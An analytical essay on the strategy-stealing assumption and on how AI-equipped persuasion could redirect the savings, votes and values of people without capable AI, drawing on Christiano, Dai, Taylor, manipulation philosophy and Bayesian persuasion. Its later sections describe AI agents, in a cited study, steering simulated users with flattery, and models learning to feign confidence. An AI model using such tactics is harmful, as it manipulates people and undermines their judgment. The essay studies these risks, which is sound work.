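# AI-equipped persuasion and the strategy-stealing assumption for people without capable AI

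## The strategy-stealing assumption and people without capable AI

The strategy-stealing assumption is roughly that if an AI with its own goals can gain influence over the far future by some plan, people can follow much the same plan, so those who start with most of the world's resources should expect to finish with most of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, set out the assumption in 2019. It still comes up in arguments about whether ordinary people could keep their place in a world full of capable machines.

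Christiano (2019) worded the assumption more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. In this version, for "any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future", a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that can capture a similar amount of "flexible influence" for them.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano called a system aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. An unaligned system is trying to do something else, and the stock example is an AI that wants a future full of paperclips. Flexible influence means resources or power whose holder can decide later how to use them. Money is the obvious example, while a warehouse of paperclips isn't very flexible unless someone will buy them.

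The influence is flexible because people mostly don't know what they want over the very long run and would like time to work it out, whereas the paperclip AI already has a definite goal. Christiano therefore pictures a person asking an AI to make money and to keep the owner in control of any company it starts and the profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The claim is then that a good plan for filling the future with paperclips should convert into a good plan for gaining influence that its holder can use for any purpose.

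Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%, split among 99 groups with 1% each. Suppose also that every group competes as well as the AI does. The AI and each human group are then in the same position, so each should expect a final share of 1%. Together, the humans should expect to keep 99%, without any group having to outcompete the AI.

### The argument from symmetry

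That reasoning comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players submits an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The shares depend on the actions and may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, X. The game is symmetric if swapping players only swaps their shares. Every player belongs to exactly one coalition, and a coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' actions. Taylor wanted to know what share a coalition can guarantee itself on average, whatever X turns out to be.

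Her first theorem shows that a minority can expect almost nothing in some games. In these games, each player chooses one of k actions, and those who choose the same action as the majority split everything. A coalition with more than half the players can pick an action at random and have all its members take it. An outsider matches that action with probability 1/k, so the outsiders together expect at most 1/k of the total, or 0.1% if there are a thousand actions. So no general strategy can protect a group with less than half the players in every game of this kind.

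The second theorem is the one that Christiano needed. A coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, can guarantee itself at least (k−1)/k of the shares, provided that it knows the policies of the others. The proof works by copying:

1. Treat everyone outside the majority as a single opponent.
2. Divide the majority into k−1 blocks, each the size of that opponent. Any players left over can do as they like.
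3. Have each block draw its actions independently from the opponent's own policy.
4. By symmetry every block now expects exactly what the opponent expects. That makes k equal expectations adding up to no more than 1, so the opponent gets at most 1/k.

Setting k to 100 gives the example of the 1% and the 99%.

The guarantee has limits. It rises in steps with the coalition's size, and a commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half the value. A coalition also has to know the strategy it is copying, and Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her blocks at least need no more secret coordination than the opponent has. She also thought context was a major problem. The best way to gain resources depends on one's situation, so a coalition has to copy how its rival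 turns a situation into a plan. She left open how anyone would infer that from the rival's behavior.

The term "strategy-stealing" predates the assumption. John Nash used a strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s to show that the second player in the board game Hex cannot have a sure win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as though they were moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The two arguments share little beyond the idea that in a symmetric position one side can use the other's play. Nash's proof doesn't show what the good strategy is, while Taylor's coalition must have access to its rival's policy. The word "stealing" is also loose, since the original owner keeps a strategy when someone else adopts it. Wei Dai, who debated the post with Christiano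 at length in its comments, complained that the word made some readers think of literal theft.

### Where copying works, and where it is only an approximation

Copying works best for gathering resources. In Christiano's post, an aligned AI can exactly copy an unaligned AI's plan for making money, and the only difference is who gets the money. He thought the same was true of most kinds of resource gathering. Some plans work by giving influence to other people, such as preferring to collaborate with those who share one's values. A group can copy these plans too, as long as its own values are common enough for it to find partners.

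Christiano thinks that today's decisions, unless they cause extinction, affect the long run mostly by changing how much weight different preferences carry. Resources matter so much in his view because controlling them is one of the main ways to give one's preferences weight.

He told Dai that he meant the assumption as a premise for argument, not as a literal truth. One could ask whether a proposed AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held, and then look separately at how it might fail. He listed eleven ways it might. Alignment may prove hard, so that nobody has a trustworthy AI to do the copying. An AI can survive a pandemic that kills its rivals. People fall out with one another, and a safe AI may be slower because a human has to approve what it does. Two further exceptions involve persuasion. Other writers on the same forum went through the list and decided that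 the assumption is more or less false and not worth anyone's time. That seems too harsh for money and land, where the exceptions are mostly about violence and bad coordination, but it is a fairer verdict on anything that depends on what people believe.

Dai also noted that people were using the phrase in two senses. In the narrow sense, a group captures its share of flexible influence. In the stronger sense, that influence also leads to an outcome the group would be content with. The symmetry argument supports only the narrow sense.

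### When only some people have capable AI

In Christiano's argument, each of the 99 human groups has an AI about as good as its rival's. Dai objected that people often cannot understand a complex or subtle strategy, and so cannot copy it. Christiano answered this line of criticism by saying that the AI he had in mind would judge the value of resources using everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources will be useful. Dai's objection therefore applies in full to people who lack such an AI.

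Capable AI is unlikely to reach everyone equally. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts disparities in AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals fairly independently, by whether a person can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Even when an agent is formally available, its price, its language or the skill it requires can put it out of reach. Some people will also decline to use one, for ethical or practical reasons. Sharp and colleagues think this divide differs from earlier technological ones because agents act as delegates, whereas older technologies were tools. Having a thousand agents is more like having a staff than a better computer, and agents can bargain and bid against each other directly, at speeds no person can follow.

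The evidence on such contests is early. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites several studies in which AI agents of unequal ability negotiate and the weaker agent predictably loses. Those results concern people with a worse agent, and applying them to people with no agent requires a small further inference. The paper leaves open whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, and notes that agents could also reduce some of the power that online platforms have over people.

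Unassisted people are those who have no capable AI acting for them. This includes anyone whose only AI assistant answers to another party, since an assistant working for the other side would not help them copy that side's strategy.

In a variation of the example, the unaligned AI still has 1%, people with capable AI hold 49%, and unassisted people hold the remaining 50%. Taylor's theorem no longer guarantees that last group anything. Her proof requires each block to play the rival's policy, and unassisted people can't do that if the policy is to run ten thousand agents around the clock. Without that symmetry, their share might hold or shrink.

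People without capable AI can still copy some strategies, and owning assets is about the easiest. Without using AI, they can buy shares in the companies that own it, or own land in a city where those companies want to build. These holdings might not grow as fast as wealth that AI manages.

Their labor may be worth much less. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that capital, resources and control over AI will become overwhelmingly more important than people as factors of production, although its authors reject the view that this path is inevitable. Even on that forecast, unassisted people may hold quite a lot:

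- Savings, which they can spend on whatever they choose.
- Property, including land and shares, which brings in income and which they can refuse to sell.
- Votes. Each adult has one however clever anybody's software is, and a majority can tax those who own the machines.
- Attention, which every seller and every campaign has to win before it can get anything else.
- Consent, in the form of a signature or a permission that someone else needs before going ahead.

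All of these count as flexible influence in Christiano's sense, because the holder can put off deciding what to use them for. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could lose influence step by step without a sudden takeover. One commenter on the paper concluded from this flexibility that shareholders who wanted to fill the world with happy lizards, or to fund art, would probably be able to, just as rich shareholders can today. The commenter also considered a public "brainwashed by algorithms" that spends the money on national AI projects producing nothing but more AI, but thought this would require some strong further conditions.

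In the lizard example, the argument relies on three assumptions: the shareholders own the money, their instructions have an effect, and they still want lizards. But people can own money without controlling what happens to it. Christiano described to Filan a very rich person who has a ton of money on paper and gives orders to subordinates, yet nothing ever seems to happen, and the person cannot find out whom to hold accountable.

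The third condition can fail while the other two hold. Suppose again that the unassisted people start with 50%, and that over ten years nobody takes any money or votes from them and every instruction they give has its effect. Over the same period, three in ten of them, with average holdings, come to want what some company or party would like them to want. The influence behind the group's original values then falls from 50% to 35%, but property records would not show the change because the group would still hold half of everything.

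Taylor's game cannot represent such a loss. She fixes the coalitions at the start, no action can move a player from one to another, and the shares go to players regardless of what they want. Outside the game, moving people between coalitions may be the easier strategy. *Partial Value Takeover Without World Takeover* argues that one can probably gain substantial control over values, and through them over the future, without taking over the world in any more traditional way.

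Such a loss would also be hard to notice. Christiano remarked in the same interview that if a society ends up wanting the wrong things, nobody is outside the system to say that it went badly and should be tried again, and the people who took the bad path are by then happy with where they are. In his exchange with Dai, he said he was particularly concerned about a more everyday case, in which people give their resources to some unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

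People without capable AI can change their minds without losing anything, as long as they revise their aims by their own judgment. Flexible influence is valuable precisely because its holders may reconsider what they want. But their savings, property, votes, attention and consent preserve their share of the future only if each group keeps pursuing its own values, whatever other groups do to change them. The definition of the strategy-stealing assumption leaves this premise unstated.

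## How persuasion breaks the assumption

The argument that persuasion can break the strategy-stealing assumption has five steps:

1. People without capable AI keep some influence, such as savings, land and votes.
2. What that influence does depends on what they want and what they decide.
3. An AI-equipped persuader, meaning a company, campaign, state or person that uses capable AI to change minds, can change those wants or decisions for less than the influence is worth to the persuader.
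4. Unassisted people can't persuade back, or shield themselves, equally well.
5. So their influence can come to serve somebody else while their holdings stay intact.

The argument depends mainly on the step about cost. Persuasion is worth attempting when it costs less than the chance of success times what success is worth to the persuader. Suppose that choosing how a household invests its savings is worth $10,000 to a fund manager, and that a long conversation persuades one household in fifty. It is then worth spending up to $200 on each attempt. A salesman who needs two days per household costs more than that, so the fund manager doesn't send him. Software that holds the same conversation for $5 is worth using on every household, even though it is no more eloquent than the salesman and the households are no more gullible than before.

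### Persuasion as fragility and asymmetric persuasion

Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail has two entries on persuasion, and it is easy to run them together.

Christiano calls one way persuasion could break the assumption "persuasion as fragility." In his example, an AI is instructed to do whatever its owner, Paul, wants. An enemy could succeed just by changing what Paul wants, without killing him or outcompeting his AI, because the AI will pursue the new aim as faithfully as the old one. Paul could refuse to talk to anyone outside very controlled settings, but he may not be willing to live like that. Christiano thought this could make persuasion a worse problem than people's physical fragility, since people are more willing to avoid a plague than to avoid each other.

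Persuasion is asymmetric when some values are easier to persuade people of than others. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win converts more easily than complicated and subtle values. Its believers can then use persuasion as a strategy that people with other values can't copy. Christiano credited Dai with emphasizing this failure and thought it ultimately more important than fragility because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI.

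In a case of pure fragility, Paul and a paperclip-maximizing AI each control a fortune and can produce equally moving speeches. After a year of speeches, Paul has signed over a tenth of his fortune to a paperclip foundation. The AI has given Paul nothing, even though he copied its strategy perfectly, because no speech affects its goal.

An example of asymmetry is a contest between two human movements with equal numbers, the same software, and members who are equally open to argument. One movement wants the tallest possible tower. The other wants some towers, some old streets, and a fair way of settling which goes where. If the tower movement gains eight converts from its rival for every two it loses, it will win. The rival loses because its message is less persuasive, not because its members are easier to persuade.

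Unassisted people can suffer from both. They have no AI for a persuader to hijack, so whoever wins them over gains less than Paul's enemy does, but they also have no AI that might have warned them. They also lack the tools to persuade many others. A man with a very persuasive creed can visit only so many homes in an evening, while a company with less persuasive ideas can talk to a million people at once. That gap comes from the tools and would exist even if every set of values were equally persuasive. It is closer to the first failure on Christiano's list, in which people have no trustworthy AI to copy strategies for them.

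### Value drift over generations

Values also change without anybody steering them. Christiano lists value drift over generations separately and calls it the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them. His descendants might still own the land but use it for things he would have hated.

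Christiano nevertheless worries perhaps ten times less about value drift between generations than about other kinds. His main reason is part morality and part decision theory. Our own values come from many generations that each gave way to the next, so he is inclined to do the same for our descendants, and anyone who thinks they are more right than their ancestors should be open to their descendants being more right still. A smaller reason was that in 2019 he saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover between generations optional. He remained somewhat worried about stranger changes, such as genetic engineering altering what people want.

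These reasons apply poorly to AI persuasion of people who have no AI. A persuaded landowner is still the same person, not a successor who grew up with other views, and the persuader chose her new views because they were useful to him. Christiano has mixed feelings about persuasion, since he endorses some kinds of argument and has some sympathy for future people influenced by more sophisticated ones. But if a brute-force search found an argument that could make someone devote themselves to maximizing the complexity of the future, he wouldn't conclude that it was probably fine for them to do so. As for the forecast, people without AI have no machine to preserve their values for them, so they will still leave the land to their children.

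### How well the premises hold

Whether people keep any influence also determines whether anyone will bother to persuade them. This connection appears in a comment by Lukas Finnveden, which regroups Christiano's list into three reasons the assumption can fail: some goals make influence easier to gather, real conflicts aren't zero-sum as Taylor's proof requires, and people want other things besides influence. Finnveden put persuasion under the first and third. Values that are easy to argue for help their holders gather influence, but only insofar as humans are an important part of the strategic environment. People also want to stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane, which a paperclip maximizer doesn't have to worry about. Neither point depends on everyone having an aligned AI. So people who lost everything would be fairly safe from persuasion, and the more they manage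 to keep, the more reason others have to persuade them.

What people want only loosely determines what their influence does. Many people have savings in pension funds and never make a decision about them, so a persuader would do better to talk to the trustees. People also profess many beliefs without acting on them. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay, separates beliefs that strongly inform action from those that mainly signal group membership, and suggests that the second kind are easier to change but matter less. A campaign could therefore change what a million people say about a company without moving much of their money.

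The same essay gives the best general reason to doubt that persuasion is easy. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation themselves, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does. The evidence mostly fits this argument. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda studies reviewed in the essay found effects of around one or two percentage points of vote share, though mostly from very small doses. MKUltra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments, didn't achieve much either.

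But that evidence is mainly about short contact with strangers. The essay guessed that partners and friends have much more influence, and that a shortage of human time for personal conversation had held persuasion back. Chatbots have since removed most of that shortage, so the old record is weak evidence of what a companion or assistant could do over several months. The essay gave a 30% chance that such a companion would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 15% for an AI that could win a stranger's trust above all other sources in one sitting, but called these "very made-up numbers". It put the whole threat at maybe a tenth the size of standard alignment failure. Later experiments are better evidence than any of these guesses.

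Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. Two car makers that each hire a brilliant AI salesman could end up with the same sales they started with. But both salesmen want the customer to buy a car, and nobody pays a third to recommend keeping the old one. Persuasion cancels out when rivals want opposite things from the same people and have similar budgets, which describes a two-party election better than it describes shopping. Even when skill and money are equal, the side whose message is easier to sell has an advantage, which brings back asymmetric persuasion. A commenter on one essay about persuasion tools thought this at least rules out paperclips, because anyone promoting them would be at a big disadvantage against a rival promoting values people find attractive. That argument offers less reassurance about flattering or simple ideas that suit whoever pays for the advertising.

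Some changes of mind are improvements. A woman whose pension fund charges triple the usual fees may learn this from a competitor's chatbot. When she moves her money, her influence starts to serve the competitor, as the argument implies, but she benefits too. Such a shift in influence is bad only if the person wouldn't endorse her change of mind if she saw clearly how it came about. Identifying those cases requires an account of manipulation.

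Dai expects attack to be easier than defense because manipulation is hard to tell apart from useful information. A persuader can train an AI on a clear signal: whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in the persuader's favor. A defender needs an AI that can tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to teach it that. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy a persuader training data from 30 million ten-minute conversations after which people report their opinions. But the essay noted that opinions reported straight after a conversation may not last or affect what people do.

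Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, was more hopeful about defense. He expected persuasion to improve slowly and gradually while defenses improved too, and predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". When a commenter asked what the defenses would be, the reply mentioned debate between AIs, without much confidence in it, and the good that things like Wikipedia already do. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, wrote that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which roughly means working out what makes an argument correct rather than merely convincing. If he's right, giving everybody an AI wouldn't be enough, because the AI couldn't identify which arguments to filter out. Kokotajlo's forecast seems more plausible for people who have the improving defenses than for people who don't.

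### Replies that give everyone an AI

Most of the debate between Christiano and Dai is about people who have AI. Dai compared their position to playing chess against a superhuman machine. A player can see the opponent taking better squares but can respond only by handing every move to an AI of their own. People who keep control are weakened by their own mistakes, while those who hand it over depend on the AI having understood what they want. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would judge resources for its user. That is a decent answer for someone who has such an AI, but it doesn't help people without one.

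Dai also worried that an assistant sincerely trying to help its user might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or offer pleasures that part of the user can't resist. People without an assistant avoid this danger, but they have almost no other advantage here.

Christiano later proposed separating deliberation (thinking about what we want, learning, and settling disagreements) from competition (making money, fighting wars, and running ads). In his example, Alice and Bob could stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but that would mean halting even ordinary economic growth that might give one of them an edge later. Instead, they let their AIs make money and keep them safe while they think at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use what the AIs have gained.

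He admitted that persuasion doesn't fit into either category. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each then has a motive to mislead the other or play on the other's fears. He didn't think that aligning AI with its user's intentions would solve this. They could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but might find it hard to trust each other when they meet again. Or they could agree early on not to use some kinds of manipulation.

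People without an AI mostly can't separate competing from working out what they want. They have to do both in the same waking hours, while other people's AIs compete to influence their thinking. They could put off the big questions until the competition is over, as people can today, but Christiano noted that years of competing change a person. An agreement against manipulation works better for them, because a whole society can adopt one and its members don't need AI to benefit. Christiano expected anyone with a lot of money to spend on ads to resist such an agreement.

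Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how much is at stake. Dai thought that more than half of the future's potential value could easily be lost because people fail to deliberate correctly, including when they are persuaded of bad ideas. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Dai asked why Christiano was so sure that people would eventually give up bad ideas, and described friends he had been unable to talk out of the belief that the 2020 American election was stolen. These estimates are guesses, and they cover far more than persuasion by AI.

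In explaining his lower figure, Christiano said he thought the main danger in the avoidable cases was that people could lock in a bad view, and he favored restricting some kinds of binding commitment. This concern applies directly to people without AI. A voter misled by a chatbot can vote differently next time, but someone persuaded to sign over a field can't get it back by changing their mind. Being misled for one afternoon can therefore do as much damage as a permanent change of values.

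In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would still go wrong if AI alignment were no longer a problem. He distinguished the labor that protects something from the values that direct the labor, as when a parent hires a guard to protect their children. He argued that human labor will almost certainly become uncompetitive in the long run, but that human values might still compete if AIs worked for them. People without capable AI have no AI working directly for their values, so they can advance those values only through whatever their money and votes can still obtain.

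Carlsmith then distinguished arms races from a problem people often confuse with them, which is that some agents' values give them an inherent advantage. Everyone in an arms race would prefer to spend less, so an agreement could help them all, but agents with an inherent advantage have no reason to agree to give it up. His main example was a "locust-like" agent that wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible, and he listed persuasion asymmetries among several others. The two car makers might agree to a truce on AI salesmen, but a movement that grows because its creed is easy to spread would refuse one.

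His remedy for the second kind of trouble is to prevent or constrain some forms of competition. He found this frightening because it requires a lot of control from above, which could go wrong too. He also conceded in the discussion afterwards that his case was "a little cheat-sy", since he could pick the rival values from all the possible ones. That objection is weaker for people without AI, because their rivals can be ordinary companies and parties that have no unusual values, only better tools.

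Christiano's simpler reply, which doesn't require anyone to own an AI, is that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Unassisted people who hold half the votes and can find a few allies could outlaw a method of persuasion they could never have used. This seems to be the strongest answer to the premise that they can't protect themselves. But it depends on the majority noticing the method and objecting to it, and the persuaders can try to weaken that objection too. Passing a law while most people still object is therefore better than planning to pass one when the problem becomes serious.

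## Persuasion, manipulation and change of values

A woman who moves her pension after a chatbot tells her about the fees has a good reason to change her mind. Other people change theirs because someone lied to them or pressured them until they gave in. Philosophers distinguish these kinds of influence mostly by how they affect the person's ability to choose.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate the main kinds of influence with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, which openly gives people reasons or incentives that they can weigh and turn down. Threatening to fire anyone who goes home would be coercion if it left the team no acceptable alternative. If she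 had no power to fire anyone, the threat would be deception, because it would work by giving the team a false belief.

Manipulation is harder to define, but roughly, it means influencing people by deceiving them or by exploiting or bypassing their reasoning. Unlike coerced people, who can usually say exactly what happened, manipulated people may not know why they acted as they did.

Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. The paper therefore uses "persuasion" to cover both.

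Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. Some nudges look more like manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures mean the same thing. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to describe the risk one way or the other. But that doesn't justify choosing a description in order to manipulate the patient, just as being unable to avoid bumping into people on a packed subway car doesn't justify pushing a rival out of the door on purpose.

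### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. In one of their examples, a person who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking but worries about gaining weight. Friends who know this quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides not to drink. The articles are accurate and the decision is better, but the friends have still manipulated the person because they steered the decision without the person knowing. Openly showing off martinis to someone who shouldn't drink would only be temptation.

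Guilt trips and nagging are the obvious counterexamples, because the target can see what is happening. A parent knows that a nagging teenager wants a new phone. Susser and colleagues accept that open guilt trips therefore aren't manipulation. They say that a target who can't resist has been coerced, and one who could resist but gives in has acted on bad reasons. This keeps the definition tidy, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily mean when they complain of being manipulated.

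On a second account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would fit, though such messages probably don't work. Taken literally, the account covers very little, since somebody who gives in to flattery or peer pressure has still deliberated. A looser version, which counts any influence that isn't rational, covers too much. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets may give smokers no new information, and a good suit on a first date is weak evidence of what its wearer is like, but neither is clearly manipulative.

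The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. This trickery account fits Iago well, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. It fits nagging less well, because a parent who gives in and buys a child a phone may have no false belief or inappropriate feeling, and may just want some quiet.

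Nagging fits best with the fourth account, which treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor, without being convinced that it's the best course. But a con artist can misdirect a victim without pressure, and most of the philosophers who write about pressure say only that some manipulation involves it.

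Noggle has since tried to explain both trickery and pressure with a single account. In his 2025 "Mistake Account", he argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgment. It is still disputed whether pressure always works through weakness of will. Others have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, thinks cases of manipulation resemble each other more or less closely, with no sharp boundary. That seems to match how people use the word, but it makes particular cases harder to decide.

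### Manipulation by AI systems

Susser and colleagues require the manipulator to intend the hidden influence. This requirement is hard to apply to software, which may influence people in ways its designers never planned. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible definitions based on whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

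A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks might do better if its users became more predictable. Intent requires more than an incentive. Under this definition, a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior serves some objective, whether or not the system is conscious.

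A system could learn to manipulate people even if its designers didn't intend it to. Language models learn from text that includes manipulative people, and training on human approval can reward whatever wins approval, so if raters tend to trust an authoritative tone, a model may learn to sound sure when it's wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out this kind of learning, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Dropping intent from the definition of manipulation also causes a problem, because a single random action during training could then count.

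Intent matters less for the strategy-stealing assumption than it would in court, because a landowner persuaded to sign over a field loses it whether or not anyone planned to persuade them. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI relies on harm, but harm is also a poor criterion here, because persuasion can benefit the persuader without leaving the target noticeably worse off.

El-Sayed and colleagues look instead at how persuasive AI works, and list six mechanisms:

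- Trust and rapport, which a system can build with politeness, flattery, agreement or claims to share the user's interests.
- Anthropomorphism, as when a chatbot has a human name or talks about its feelings.
- Personalization, which fits the message to what the system knows of the user's views, mood or personality.
- Deception and lack of transparency, including false claims to expertise.
- Manipulative strategies such as threats, fearmongering or making people doubt their own judgment.
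- Changes to how choices appear, such as setting a default or picking only the favorable facts.

Some of these, such as personalization, are harmless on their own. A considerate friend might draw on someone's history of burnout when explaining why they should take a holiday. A manipulator can use the same kind of knowledge to find an anxious person to frighten. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm done by the process, when an influence degrades someone's reasoning, from harm done by the outcome. Good arguments for a healthier diet don't degrade anyone's reasoning, but they could still lead to an eating disorder.

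Unlike a poster, a chatbot can adjust to each reply and move someone over a long period in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) tested AI agents that were told to lead simulated users toward bad decisions. One agent talked to a user who was wondering whether to report misconduct at work. It complimented his father, and later reassured him by mentioning his dog and his love of Formula 1. Because the user was simulated, the conversation shows what a model will do on instruction, but very little about how well it works on people.

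### Beliefs, decisions and values

Suppose a developer uses a chatbot to get a woman to sell a field she means to leave to her children. The chatbot might change a belief, so that she expects the field to flood. It might cause a decision shift, in which she sells but still wants to provide for her children. Or it might cause a value shift, in which she comes to want the developer's new town for its own sake.

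One effect can occur without the others. She might believe in the flood and keep the field anyway, or sell it because the chatbot has worn her out, without changing any belief. The effects also last for different lengths of time. Correcting a false belief can undo a decision shift if the decision is still reversible, while a value shift affects every later decision about her money and her vote.

It's hard to tell the two apart from outside, and Carroll and colleagues warn that there may be no clear line between a person's beliefs and preferences. One rough check is to show her that the flood map was wrong. If she then wants the field back, her values probably hadn't changed, but if she immediately finds another reason for selling, they may have.

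### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can shift decisions without lying or changing anyone's values. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge is perfectly rational and minds both kinds of error equally, so the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

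The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly. Each defendant is probably innocent, so the judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation. If the investigation is perfect, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three sevenths of the innocent. Among 100 defendants, the results are:

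| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the defendant really is guilty:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, but the result barely changes without this assumption. If the investigation pointed to guilt for 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would convict 59 defendants, each almost 51% likely to be guilty.

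The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. Evidence can move the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt up or down in a particular case, but her beliefs must average 30% over all the cases. If she convicts a share q of defendants, and each conviction needs a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, then 0.5 × q can't exceed 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6. To reach that limit, the prosecutor has to make sure that no guilty defendant is acquitted.

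The judge gains nothing from this. She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is 70 cases in 100, but she would have been right just as often if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time. Being more suspicious of the 60 results that point to guilt wouldn't help, since acquitting those defendants would also be right half the time, so she needs a test of her own to do better.

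The method works because the judge acquits by default, so evidence that makes her surer of a defendant's innocence does the prosecutor no harm. In general, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain when the listener wouldn't already do what the persuader wants and a slight change in belief wouldn't change the listener's action. Many households are in that position with their savings, because they leave the money where it is and a small doubt wouldn't make them move it.

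A more cautious judge would convict fewer innocent people. If she required a 90% probability of guilt, by the same reasoning she would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of defendants, only slightly more than the 30% who are guilty. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. A prosecutor who aims for 50% when she requires 60% gets no convictions. Persuaders may also know less about their audience than this one does. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty and must design the evidence knowing only that the court convicts 40% of them.

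The least realistic part of the prosecutor example is the honest report, because no general law makes a salesman disclose everything he finds. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn in private and then reveals only what suits him, as long as listeners can verify what he reveals. That result doesn't cover a chatbot whose design nobody can inspect, which would probably be less successful than the prosecutor with careful listeners and more successful with trusting ones.

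The prosecutor isn't clearly a manipulator under any of the four accounts. He hides nothing, engages the judge's reason and applies no pressure, and her belief that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty is correct. Michael Klenk's account comes closer to including him. Klenk thinks manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to the target, and this prosecutor cares only about convictions. Even so, a definition of manipulation won't identify every case in which one party steers another's decisions for its own ends.

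### Which changes breach the assumption

Changing a person's beliefs violates the strategy-stealing assumption only when somebody acts on those beliefs. Changing a person's decision violates it if the decision commits money, land or votes to ends that the person wouldn't have chosen with a clearer view of the facts. Changing a person's values may or may not violate it, since people also revise their values for good reasons.

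One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the person would endorse the change on informed reflection. In Allen Wood's similar account, which Susser and colleagues partly follow, manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about the matter clearly and without error. Carroll and colleagues discuss a practical version for recommender systems, in which a platform asks users beforehand what they want from it and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

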